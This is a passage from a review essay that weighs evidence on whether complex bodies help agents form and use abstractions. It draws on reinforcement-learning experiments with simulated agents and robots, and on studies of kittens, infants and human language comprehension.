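| Humanoid, giant | 0 | 3 | 12 | 35 |

These results give some support to the argument for complex bodies. The hierarchical method outperformed the best older method without hierarchy for the humanoid in all three mazes, but not for the point in any of them. The difference is larger when the recordings contain only short trips that the agent has to join together. With those recordings, in the medium maze, the humanoid's success rate was 12% with the plain method and 88% with the hierarchical one, while the point's rose only from 70% to 74%.

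But the point could also benefit from hierarchy. In the giant maze, with the ordinary recordings, the hierarchical method got it to the goal 46% of the time, while the plain method never did. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer hierarchical method that brought the point to 99.5% of its goals in the medium maze, against 86.2% for the best of six older methods. The new method also differs from the older ones in other ways, so hierarchy may not explain all of the improvement.

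The bodies also differ in how long their tasks take. The longest task takes about 600 steps for the point, 1,000 for the four-legged robot and 3,000 for the humanoid. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two legged bodies also have to learn how to move as well as where to go. A fairer comparison would slow the point down until it also needed 3,000 steps. The results for the point suggest that this would matter, since the plain method's success fell from 63% to zero as the maze grew, even though the body stayed the same.

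Zhou and Kao's own method did about as well as the hierarchical method or better in all nine mazes, so even the humanoid didn't need a hierarchy once it had finished learning. The hierarchical method worked only when it predicted compressed descriptions of subgoals instead of their full detail, but adding the same compressed descriptions to Zhou and Kao's method made it worse in the giant mazes. An abstraction that makes one part of a problem manageable can apparently discard detail that another part needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy from recorded data.

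On the benchmark's robot arm tasks, the hierarchical method often did worse than the plain one. When the agent received the exact positions of everything, hierarchy reduced success at moving a single cube from 53% to 15%, and with two cubes from 36% to 6%. When it received camera images instead, with the same arm and tasks, hierarchy raised success from 60% to 89% with one cube and from 10% to 39% with two. Tuning may explain some of these results, because Zhou and Kao more than doubled their own method's score on the single cube by changing two settings. Still, having a jointed body didn't guarantee that hierarchy would help. The longest of these arm tasks takes about 400 steps, fewer than the point agent needs for its longest route.

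Each subgoal in these experiments is a particular situation, such as a certain place in a certain maze. The experiments therefore show how useful it is to break up a long task, not how useful it is to know a general fact about mazes or cubes.

### The same task in a grid and in a room

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent that had learned a verb with some objects could apply it to others. Their agent had a first-person view of a simulated room and 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping and turning things. It learned to find a large set of objects but to lift only some of them. When the researchers told it to lift the rest, it did so almost perfectly. After similar training with "put", it placed over 90% of the new objects correctly on a bed or a tray.

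The agent had more trouble with "not". It learned to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box", and Hill and colleagues then tested it with objects it had never met in a negative instruction. After training with six objects, it succeeded 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance with two objects to choose from. They suspect that it had memorised which objects to pick for each instruction. Its success rate rose to 60% with 40 training objects and 78% with 100. The body was the same throughout, so the improvement came from more varied experience.

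A second version of the "put" task tested whether the world mattered. It took place on a flat grid, which the agent saw from above, and the agent had only four moves. It picked up an object by stepping onto it. In both worlds, agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and then had to put the other seven there.

| World | Actions | View | Success in training | Success with the other seven objects |
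|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 | Whole grid, fixed | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid | 4 | Small window centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Grid | 4 | Large window centred on the agent | not given | 0.64 |
| 3D room | 26 | Through the agent's eyes | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The centred view closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary grid and the room without adding any actions. Comparing only the ordinary grid and the room could therefore have suggested that a richer body leads to better abstractions. Having to remember things out of view can't explain the better generalisation, because the large window always showed the entire room. The centred view probably helps because the agent always appears in the same place in it. Stepping onto an object then looks much the same wherever it happens, and the agent doesn't have to learn it separately for each part of the grid.

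Each condition had only five agents, and scores varied a good deal within each condition, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. Bodies normally provide a centred view, because eyes move with the head, but a programmer can also provide one with a few lines of code. The agent on the grid benefited from this view without having a head or extra actions.

Another experiment examined the effect of variety in what an agent sees. Two networks had to pick out objects by combinations of colour and shape that had never come up in training, as in "find a red ball". The first saw a single still image of two objects and answered left or right. The second, identical except for its final layer, controlled an agent that walked up to the object it chose. The first was right 80% of the time and the second every time.

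The moving agent may have done better because it saw many more pictures of each object, from many distances and angles, and not because acting teaches something that looking can't. Hill and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. Training the first network on video recorded by the moving agent would separate the two explanations. If that network then did as well as the agent, the advantage would lie in the variety of the images, which a system without a body can get from other people's cameras.

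Language doesn't seem to explain the results either. In one version of the grid, agents got no instructions and had to learn by trial and error which kind of object earned a reward. They also did well above chance with new combinations of colour and shape. These results concern how agents acquire abstractions in simple simulated worlds. In the 3D room, for instance, the agent lifts a helicopter with much the same commands as a pencil, though a real hand would have to grip the two differently.

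### Bodies that make control easier

The passive walker is the extreme case of a body that replaces knowledge. It is a pair of mechanical legs with knees that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin uses a walker from 2001 to argue that the shape and arrangement of a body can carry out decisions that a robot would otherwise have to compute. Reinforcement learning research usually counts such effects as part of the environment, and Martin thinks this leads designers to neglect them. A passive walker has no use for knowledge because it has no choices to make. It can also do only one thing, so it provides little evidence about agents that have to handle many tasks.

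In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures. Each creature had a spherical head and up to ten limbs, and it learned to control them from scratch over five million steps. The program then picked four creatures at random and copied the body of the best one with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs. The copy inherited none of its parent's learning, so it also had to learn from scratch. Each run tried about 4,000 bodies over about ten generations. Some populations evolved on flat ground, some evolved on rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and some had to push a box to a target across the rough ground.

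Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each of the three environments and trained them on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or steering a ball. In seven of the eight, bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground. The gap was wider when training time was cut to a fifth. Bodies also became easier to control over the generations. Among the top 100, the training time needed to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations, even though the program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training. Bodies that learned faster tended to waste less energy, and evolution also favoured more stable bodies.

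Creatures from all three environments ended up with about 16 degrees of freedom, so the better bodies were not more complex in the sense relevant to the argument. They differed in shape: those from rough ground were longer and lower, and those that pushed boxes developed forward-reaching arms like pincers. The experiment shows that a well-shaped body can reduce the amount an agent has to learn. It doesn't measure how well a body lets an agent use knowledge it already has, because each creature had to learn its movements anew for every task, whereas researchers now share control policies across different real robots.

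If a good body reduces the need for control, one might ask why an agent with a good body needs much of a controller at all. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, looked for an answer with round agents on a simulated racetrack. Each could go fast or slowly, turn left or turn right, and had two sensors that detected walls. The researchers varied the reach of the sensors and kept the track and the four movements fixed. They measured morphological computation, the work that a body's interaction with its surroundings saves the controller, as

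$$\Psi_{MC} = I(S_{t+1};\, S_t \mid A_t)$$

which is the information that the present sensor readings $S_t$ carry about the next ones when the action $A_t$ is already known. They measured the complexity of the controller partly by how much its two halves depend on each other.

Among agents that learned to avoid the walls, the more the interaction with the track contributed, the simpler the controller was. In successful agents that had to learn a model of what their movements lead to, the controller became more complex for about 400 steps and then much simpler. In unsuccessful agents it stayed complex. When the researchers cut the link between the two halves, agents that had to learn the model did noticeably worse. Agents that were given an accurate model did almost as well as before, staying clear of the walls 33.7% of the time with the link cut and 33.8% with it intact.

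Langer and Ay compare this to a child on a bicycle, who expects riding slowly to be easier and has to discover that speed keeps the bicycle upright. Their agents are far simpler than a child, with three bits of sensor input and two bits of memory. The successful group was the best third of the agents, and some of these were still stuck against a wall more than 80% of the time. Within those limits, the need for a complex controller depended on whether the agent still had to learn how its world works, and it arose in agents with only four movements.

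## Agents that build abstractions from their own senses and actions

In most experiments on simulated agents, researchers choose the abstractions, such as doorways or nearby places to walk to. An agent that starts with only sensor readings and motor commands has to form its own. A few projects have studied whether an agent can do this, and fewer have measured whether it then performs better at any task.

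### Twelve layers from one touch sensor

Ring wrote his thought experiment around 2013 and posted it in 2021. He begins with Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, which had asked visitors to its website to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. In his view, Cyc lacked the experience that lets a person answer by imagining what it is like to lift each object. He proposes that all knowledge consists of predictions about what an agent would sense if it behaved in a certain way.

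Ring calls such a prediction a forecast. It combines an option with a quantity to predict:

$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_{k-1} + z_k \;\middle|\; \pi, \beta, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the option's policy and $\beta$ its stopping probability. The agent adds up a number $c$ at each step and adds a final number $z$ when the option stops at step $k$. To forecast the distance to a wall, it walks towards the wall with $c = 1$ for each step and $z = 0$. To forecast whether a basketball shot will succeed, it uses $c = 0$, and $z = 1$ if the ball goes in. The agent learns by comparing successive estimates. If it expects ten steps to the wall and after one step expects eight more, it moves its first estimate towards nine.

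Either number can be a forecast, so the agent can make predictions about its own predictions. Ring uses this to build knowledge in layers for an imaginary robot, a cylinder on wheels with a camera and a finger. Its five actions are to roll forward, roll backward, turn 30 degrees left, turn 30 degrees right, and extend the finger, which has a touch sensor at its tip. The camera's pixels arrive in scrambled order, and the agent doesn't know which of its inputs come from the camera.

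| Layer | What the agent would do | What it predicts | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extend the finger | The touch signal | Something is right in front of me |
| 2 | Turn left once | The layer 1 forecast after the turn | Something is just to my left |
| 4 | Turn until the layer 1 forecast is high | The layer 1 forecast at the end | Something is next to me |
| 5 | Roll forward until the layer 4 forecast is high | The number of steps | How far away the nearest thing ahead is |
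| 7 | Roll forward while something stays close on one side | The number of steps | There is a wall beside me |

Layer 7 separates walls from pillars by forecasting an expected count. The forecast is 1.9 beside a pillar that the robot passes in two steps and about 8.8 beside a wall 20 steps long. It can't exceed 10, because the layer's option has at least a 10% chance of stopping at every step. Higher layers combine such forecasts. A room is a place with walls fairly close on four sides, and a doorway is a place with something close on both sides and a room a few steps ahead. For layer 12, Ring sketches how the agent could tell a kitchen from a living room by which rooms it can reach from each.

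The everyday meanings fit only roughly, because a forecast depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the world. A robot with its back to a wall needs six turns to face it. If the turning option has a 10% chance of stopping early at each turn, the layer 4 forecast is only about 0.53, even though the wall is definitely there. Distances depend on the body too, since a robot with larger wheels would need fewer steps to cross the same room.

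The thought experiment gives good reason to think that predictions about a single touch sensor can represent walls, rooms and doorways, and that five actions are enough to define them. It doesn't show that an agent would learn any of this. Ring chose every forecast by hand and leaves open how an agent could choose its own. He also assumed unlimited experience and a perfect learner that finds any regularity in its inputs. He does point to a real system, Horde, that trained thousands of forecasts at once from one stream of experience. The imaginary agent also has no goal, so the thought experiment can't show whether the agent would benefit from its knowledge.

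### Hidden objects and a block on a table

Gary Drescher had built a working program with similar aims by 1991. He based it on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children construct their understanding of the world by acting in it. The program simulated an infant that could move its hand, shift its gaze, grasp and let go. It learned rules for what result a given action has in a given context.

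Some results depend on things the infant can't currently sense. For example, reaching to one spot may end in a touch only some of the time. If a reach that has just succeeded usually succeeds again, the program creates a new true-or-false item for the unknown condition behind the success. In effect the item means "there is an object at that spot", and it can remain true while the infant looks elsewhere. Ring credits the program with a rudimentary understanding of object permanence, the fact that things still exist when nobody perceives them. He also thinks the program formed a few clear levels of abstraction, but doubts that its method could support many more.

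In *Autonomous Learning of High-Level States and Actions in Continuous Environments*, Mugan and Kuipers (2012) tested whether such learning is useful. Their agent controlled a simulated arm above a table with a block on it. The agent could push the hand along three axes and release the block. The hand grasped the block automatically when it touched the block in the right place. At first, the agent could tell only whether each quantity it observed was rising, falling or steady.

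The agent looked for pairs of events in which the second was more likely than usual after the first. It then added conditions and thresholds that made each prediction more reliable. Such a threshold is a state abstraction. For example, it might divide hand positions into those where a push moves the block and those where it doesn't. When a prediction became reliable enough, the agent turned it into a plan for producing the second event by bringing about the first. Plans could call other plans, down to the level of motor commands.

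The agent explored for 250,000 steps, about three and a half hours of simulated time, without a task. Mugan and Kuipers then asked it to move the block in a given direction, knock it to the floor or pick it up. They compared it with conventional reinforcement learners that had spent the same number of steps practising only these tasks.

A conventional learner that chose a new command at every step was much worse at moving the block than the exploring agent. Another that chose a command only every tenth step did at least as well as the exploring agent. The researchers then added two floating objects that the agents could see but not affect. Both conventional learners got much worse, while the exploring agent was largely unaffected. Its abstractions apparently helped it ignore the irrelevant objects, but the learners also used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value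 of the abstractions.

Much of the agent's perception was built in. Instead of pixels, it received the positions of the hand and block, including useful quantities such as the distance between their edges. But it had to learn what belonged to its own body. It counted a quantity as part of itself if the agent could change that quantity quickly and reliably in both directions. By this standard, a tool or a cursor on a screen could become part of the body.

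### Containment with four moves

*Behavior Is Everything* (Hay, Stark and colleagues, 2018) gave an even simpler agent a use for the concept of a container. The agent moved around a flat world of 20 by 37 pixels in four directions, saw only the 3-by-3 patch around itself, and could signal yes or no. It could be inside a container, unlike the grid agent in the argument for complex bodies, which has the same four moves.

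Hay and colleagues treat a concept as behaviour that ends in a signal. The agent uses some concepts to check whether something is true, such as whether it is in a container, and others to make it true, for example by climbing into one. To check whether it is in a container, the agent can move down until it meets a surface, then look for a corner on the left and another on the right. Each of these checks is an earlier concept. The agent can call it like an extra action and receive its yes-or-no answer as an extra observation.

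The researchers compared agents that learned each task from scratch with agents that could reuse earlier concepts. Some of the second group had lessons designed for the task, while others had to find the useful concepts in a larger shared set. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | From scratch | Reuse, tailored lessons | Reuse, shared lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a situation (average) | 74.5 | 84.9 | 80.2 |
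| Telling two objects from one | 52.6 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| Bringing a situation about (average) | 52.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Getting into a container with a look-alike nearby | 48.4 | 82.0 | 71.2 |

An agent that had learned from scratch might walk up to the look-alike container and give up. An agent that could reuse concepts climbed in, found that a wall was missing, climbed out and went to the real container. In another test, the researchers took away the four basic moves and left the agents only their earlier concepts. The agents' success rate at bringing about situations fell only from 74.5% to 71.6% with tailored lessons and stayed at about 75% with shared ones, so they were using what they had learned.

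The agents with reuse also had more training in total, because they had already practised the earlier concepts. Hay and colleagues argue that benefiting from this extra experience is the point of their method. That's reasonable, but a better control would have given the agents without reuse the same amount of practice. The figures are also from the best of five training runs and, for tailored lessons, the best of up to three lesson plans.

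The researchers also trained a neural network that saw the whole scene as a still image but could not act. It recognised situations correctly 79.9% of the time, about as well as the agents on average. The agents were clearly better at telling containers from look-alikes with a gap in the wall. Their advantage was even larger at judging whether an object could be pushed, which often isn't visible in a still image. Acting, even with only four moves, therefore helped with some concepts.

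The researchers chose which concepts to teach and rewarded the agent for correct answers, so it learned how to test for containment without discovering that containment was worth testing for.

### How a robot's skills became symbols

In *From Skills to Symbols*, the most ambitious of these experiments, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) gave a physical robot a set of skills and had it work out which facts it needed to plan with them. Konidaris says in Brown University's *Researchers help robots think and plan in the abstract* that when a robot carries out a plan with many steps, a programmer has almost always told it "how to think about the world".

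They start from the question of when one skill can follow another. Each skill $o$ has a set of states $I_o$ in which it can begin, its precondition, and a set of states in which it can end, its effect. If a robot has just carried out skill $o_1$, it can be certain of being able to carry out $o_2$ when

$$\text{Effect}(o_1) \subseteq I_{o_2}$$

that is, when every state in which the first skill can end is one in which the second can begin. To check a longer plan, the robot repeats this test for each pair of neighbouring skills. It therefore needs a name for each of these sets and can ignore all other distinctions between states. The names are its symbols. "The cupboard is open", for instance, names a set of states that opening the cupboard leads to and that picking up a bottle inside it requires.

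Most skills change only part of the world. Opening a cupboard, for example, doesn't affect a cooler across the room. The method therefore splits each state into parts that can change separately and records which parts each skill changes. Real skills can also fail, so in the robot experiment each symbol represents a probability distribution over states instead of a definite set of them. The planner then estimates how likely a plan is to succeed.

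The robot, named Anathema Device, had wheels, two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cooler, a cupboard, a bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. The researchers programmed ten skills, such as driving to the cupboard, opening the cooler and picking up the bottle. Several constraints made the task awkward:

- The robot needed both hands to open the cooler or the cupboard, so it couldn't open either while holding the bottle.
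- The open cupboard door blocked the switch.
- The light was so bright that the robot couldn't find the bottle in the cupboard while it was on.

The researchers had the robot carry out skills 167 times, choosing the skills by hand to cover the possibilities. The robot recorded its position, its joint angles and a 3D image of the scene before and after each one. From these recordings it learned symbols for facts such as "the robot is at the cooler", "the robot's hands are free" and "the switch is up". It formed no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because the bottle had to be there if it was neither in the cooler nor in the robot's hand. Brown University reports that the complete description was 126 lines long.

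In the first test, the robot had to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, starting with both closed and the light on. It opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard and then went back for the bottle. An ordinary planning program found this plan in 5 milliseconds, and a plan for moving the bottle back in 4. Aligning the camera images could take far longer, up to 45 seconds.

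The plan takes at least 11 skills. If each skill lasts half a minute and the robot sends 20 commands a second, that is 6,600 commands, far too many to plan one by one. Planning with skills alone still isn't easy, because ten skills can form $10^{11}$ sequences of that length. The symbols let the planner rule out a sequence without moving the robot or predicting what its camera would show. But Konidaris and colleagues never ran the robot without its symbols, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the symbols helped.

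An error in compressing the images led the robot to conclude, wrongly, that driving to the cupboard had a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. The robot also couldn't reason about things it couldn't see. The researchers filled in hidden areas with the last image of them, which supplied the object permanence that Drescher's infant had to learn. *Learning Portable Representations* adds that the symbols don't generalise beyond the task in which the robot learned them. For example, the symbol for being at the cupboard stands for a region on one map, so it would be useless if someone moved the cupboard.

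The skills were the largest part of what the agent was given. As Konidaris points out, a method that starts from skills avoids creating abstract states that no skill can connect, but its success then depends on finding good skills.

### Did the robot gain more?

Konidaris and colleagues describe three agents that have to fetch a key and open a lock: one on a small grid, one on a large grid and one that is a real robot. Without skills, the problem gets harder from each agent to the next. But if each agent can already walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the lock and open it, all three can plan with the same four facts: whether the agent is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it has the key and whether the lock is open. A more complex body thus means the abstraction leaves out more detail, but the abstract plan stays the same.

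They also tested their method on a simulated figure in a computer game, where it had to climb ladders, pull handles and unlock a door to reach treasure. The planner used symbols that the agent had learned itself. It took 35 milliseconds to find a 14-skill plan for getting the key, and 181 milliseconds to find a 42-skill plan for getting the treasure and returning home. These plans are longer than the robot's, although the figure's position is just two numbers. The robot had more detail to leave out, but the figure also needed to plan many steps ahead.

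The robot shows most clearly why an agent needs abstractions, because it had no practical way to plan in terms of motor commands and images. However, the clearest measured improvement was in Hay and colleagues' agent with four moves, even allowing for its extra training. This is evidence against premise 2, that such an agent has little behaviour for abstract knowledge to change. No experiment here gave a simple agent and a complex one the same learned concepts and compared how much each improved.

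### Sutton's OaK proposal

In each of these projects, people made some of the choices that a fully independent agent would have to make. Ring chose the forecasts, Mugan and Kuipers chose the quantities to track, Hay and colleagues chose the concepts, and Konidaris and colleagues chose the skills. In 2025 Richard Sutton proposed a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which the agent would keep making such choices itself for as long as it runs.

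The agent would repeat five steps. It constructs new features, which are functions of what it has sensed so far. It picks promising features and sets itself the task of reaching states where they are strong. It learns an option for each task, then a model of where the option leads and how much reward it brings on the way. Finally, it plans with these models. For example, an agent that had formed a feature for bright light might learn to reach the window, learn how long that takes, and then use "go to the window" as a single step in its plans.

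The agent would keep the features that prove useful for planning and learning and replace the rest. This would make premise 1, that knowledge is valuable only through the actions it changes, almost a rule for what to learn. It would also connect acquiring abstractions with using them, which are separate in Ring's thought experiment.

OaK is a research plan. Sutton said it depends on two problems that had no reliable solution: how to keep neural networks from losing their ability to learn over time, and how to generate new features more effectively. The design requires only a stream of observations, actions and rewards, so it could apply to a program that types as well as to a robot.

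## Studies of people and animals

Human infants form abstractions from their own senses and actions. Adults teach them a great deal, but no researcher chooses their concepts or skills. Psychologists have tested how much babies' own movements contribute to this learning. They have also studied whether people born without arms or sight lack knowledge that, according to some theories, depends on having arms or sight. Most of this research is about how people acquire abstractions. How much people benefit from using them is harder to study, because researchers can't remove an adult's concept of a container and measure how much worse the adult then does at kitchen tasks.

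### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that supporters of embodiment still cite. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, then put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a circle and pulled the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked stayed off the deep side, while those that had only ridden showed no sign of telling the sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

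In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding had simply made the kittens reluctant to respond to anything they saw. They had the same kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other.

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the riders failed because they had little reason to pay attention. In 1988 they let some kittens that couldn't walk about watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to see the drop, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. The kittens that watched the cars moved their heads a lot, though, and head movements help to reveal depth because near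 things shift across the view more than far ones. So the experiment doesn't show whether the kittens learned because they paid attention or because they produced their own movement. It suggests that walking isn't necessary, since controlling a single switch was enough for one group.

Held's experiments with adults led to a similar dispute. People who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Several other laboratories then found that people who were moved passively adapted as well as those who moved themselves, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps because it provides information that a person can also get in other ways.

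The kittens in the carousel all had the same kind of body, so the experiment can't show whether a complex body is better than a simple one. Telling a drop from a floor is also a fairly low-level ability. At most, the results support the view that animals acquire some perceptual abstractions more easily, or perhaps only, when they have some control over what they see.

### Crawling, driving and staying put

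Many infants start to crawl at around eight months. At about the same age, they get better at finding hidden objects and become wary of heights. Their brains are also maturing, so the timing alone is little evidence that crawling causes these changes. In 1988, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos compared infants of eight and a half months who crawled on hands and knees, infants who couldn't crawl but had used a wheeled baby walker at home, and infants who had no experience of moving around. The first two groups did better at searching for hidden objects than the third. Infants who crawled on their bellies did not have this advantage, possibly because belly crawling takes so much effort that they have little attention left for their surroundings.

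The results from infants who used walkers suggest that the experience of moving around matters more than the particular movements of crawling. But parents had decided which infants got a walker, and the families that provided one may have differed in other ways. A later experiment on wariness of heights avoided this problem by randomly assigning infants who couldn't yet crawl either to practise driving a small powered vehicle or to a control group. The infants who drove became more sensitive to the way a scene flows past when one moves, and more wary of heights. The gain in sensitivity accounted statistically for the link between moving around and wariness.

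Driving such a vehicle takes far fewer kinds of movement than crawling, so infants can apparently get the benefit from a very simple action. This fits the result with the go-cart kittens better than another of Held's results, in which adults who steered their own wheelchairs did not adapt to prisms. The infants had much more practice than the adults, and they were learning a new skill rather than revising one they had used for years. Wariness of heights is also less abstract than knowing where a hidden object is.

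Children with severe motor impairments provide a stricter test of whether moving around is necessary, but the evidence is thin and mixed. In a 1980s study, seven infants with spina bifida, a spinal condition that had delayed their crawling, got much better at finding hidden objects only after they began to move around. In 2002, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested young children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles so much that many children with it never walk. These children did about as well as healthy children on a search task that required remembering locations.

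The two results would be consistent if moving around speeds up the learning of spatial facts, and children who can't move around learn them later by other means. The children with muscular atrophy could look around, talk and ask people to take them places. They were also well past the age at which most infants crawl, so the test could have missed an earlier delay. The study is evidence against the claim that children must walk or crawl to learn where things are, but it can't show what a child with no control over anything would learn.

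### Infants with sticky mittens

Three-month-old infants can rarely pick anything up. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave some of them mittens covered in the soft side of Velcro and toys with patches of the hooked side, so that a toy stuck to a mitten on contact. After playing this way for ten minutes a day over two weeks, the infants reached for toys seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for infants without training.

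*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed and found only weak support for the effect on reaching. In one of the main studies, infants who wore the mittens went from spending 12% of their time reaching and grasping to 30%, while infants who only watched their parents move the toys went from 5% to 12%. But the mittened infants already reached more than twice as much before training, so they may just have been more advanced. Other papers reused the same infants, which makes the effect look better replicated than it is. One study found that ordinary mittens improved reaching more than sticky ones did.

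In 2022, Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues then reported a larger test in Sweden, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, whose plan they had published before collecting the data. Klaus Libertus had led some of the earlier studies that found an effect. The researchers randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds to two weeks with sticky mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. They counted how often the infants reached for a toy before and after this period, and tracked their fingers with motion sensors.

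| Group of 32 infants | Reaches before | Reaches after |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Watched a parent | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

All three groups improved with age, and the infants who had no training improved slightly more than the others. The sensor data showed no benefit from training either. Parents recorded only about 90 minutes of mitten training on average, but the result was the same among infants with at least an hour.

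The mittens seem to have a more reliable effect on how infants interpret other people's reaches. In the usual test, an infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant loses interest. The toys then swap places, and the hand either reaches for the same toy in its new place or repeats its earlier movement and reaches the other toy. An infant who looks longer when the hand goes to the other toy has apparently treated the earlier reaches as attempts to get a particular toy. This is a simple abstraction, because "she wants the bear" leaves out the path of the hand.

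In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues let three-month-olds use the mittens for 200 seconds. Infants who practiced before the test looked longer when the hand went to the other toy, but those who practiced afterwards did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies with similar effects. They find it paradoxical that training improves infants' understanding of reaching more consistently than it improves their reaching. The experiments were based on the theory that better reaching leads to better understanding.

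Infants also show some of this understanding without any training. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed reaches to 152 three-month-olds who couldn't yet pick things up. The reaches varied in whether the hand took a direct path, what it did to the object and whether it had to touch the object to affect it. The infants could tell efficient reaches from inefficient ones, although a combined analysis with five earlier experiments found larger effects in infants who had trained with mittens. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants of the same age could learn by watching that someone was reaching for a particular object or a particular place. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, pooled two decades of such data and report that infants come to expect efficient, goal-directed reaches after training, but under some conditions expect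 them without it.

Infants can therefore understand grasping before they have grasped anything. The training may help mainly because infants learn facts from it, such as that a toy moves with the hand that touches it. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, raise this possibility and call for research that separates the effects of motor experience from those of other information. What infants learn from the mittens is also quite narrow. In one study, the benefit disappeared when the test used different toys from the training. In another, mittens helped infants of four and a half months to see that one ball had set another in motion, but not to recognise the same relation in a new situation.

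All these conclusions depend on where infants look and for how long. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) note that some researchers doubt how much this can show, partly because young infants may have limited control over their eyes. The choice of measure can also affect the results. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) recorded where infants looked before an action finished. Across several laboratories, the infants expected the actor to take the same path as before rather than to pursue the same goal.

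### Sentences about movement

If adults use their motor systems to understand language, even abstract thought might depend on the body. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported what looked like strong evidence for this. People read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" and "You handed Art the pen", and indicated that a sentence made sense by moving one hand towards or away from their bodies. In the first experiment, which had 35 participants, responses took about 1.8 seconds on average and were 155 milliseconds faster when the movement matched the direction in the sentence. The experiments also included sentences about transferring information rather than objects, such as telling someone a story.

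Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and explained it by simulation. In their account, readers understand that Art is handing them a pen by mentally rehearsing a movement towards the body, which lets them start a real movement in the same direction sooner.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues repeated the test in 18 laboratories (*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, 2021). Both original researchers took part. The team decided in advance to treat any effect below 2.5% of the response time as negligible. The 1,278 participants who remained after exclusions heard the sentences through headphones and held down a key until they were ready to respond. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, before native English speakers let go of the key.

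| | Hand then moves towards the body | Hand then moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The matching and mismatching combinations both averaged 1,935 milliseconds, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect in native speakers ran from about −0.6% to +0.4%, whereas the original experiment found an effect of nearly 9%. The data from the six laboratories with non-native speakers are weaker evidence, because participants made so many errors that the laboratories had to discard many sentences.

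The laboratories used a 2006 version of the task, so their results don't settle whether the original version would have worked. It probably would not have, since Megan Papesh had already failed to find the effect in eight of nine experiments, including two close copies of the original. Even a real effect might not show that people simulate the meaning of the whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences end in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy". These words alone might prompt a movement just before the hand responds.

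Morey and colleagues do not think their result refutes embodied theories of language, because other tasks and brain recordings also link language to the motor system. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) still calls the effect essential evidence for embodied cognition, but acknowledges that it is unstable, particularly for sentences about other people.

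### What brain activity can show

Brain imaging results have held up better than those of the sentence task, but they are harder to interpret. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned people who were silently reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated areas in or next to the parts of the motor cortex that control the tongue, fingers and feet respectively. On the embodied interpretation, this activity is part of understanding the word.

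When someone reads "kick", their motor cortex may become active only after they have understood the word. Similarly, someone who sees a picture of a dog may think of the word "dog", but they don't need the word to recognise the animal. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) distinguishes three possibilities, all compatible with activity seen in brain scans: simulation might be necessary for understanding, it might help without being necessary, or it might do neither.

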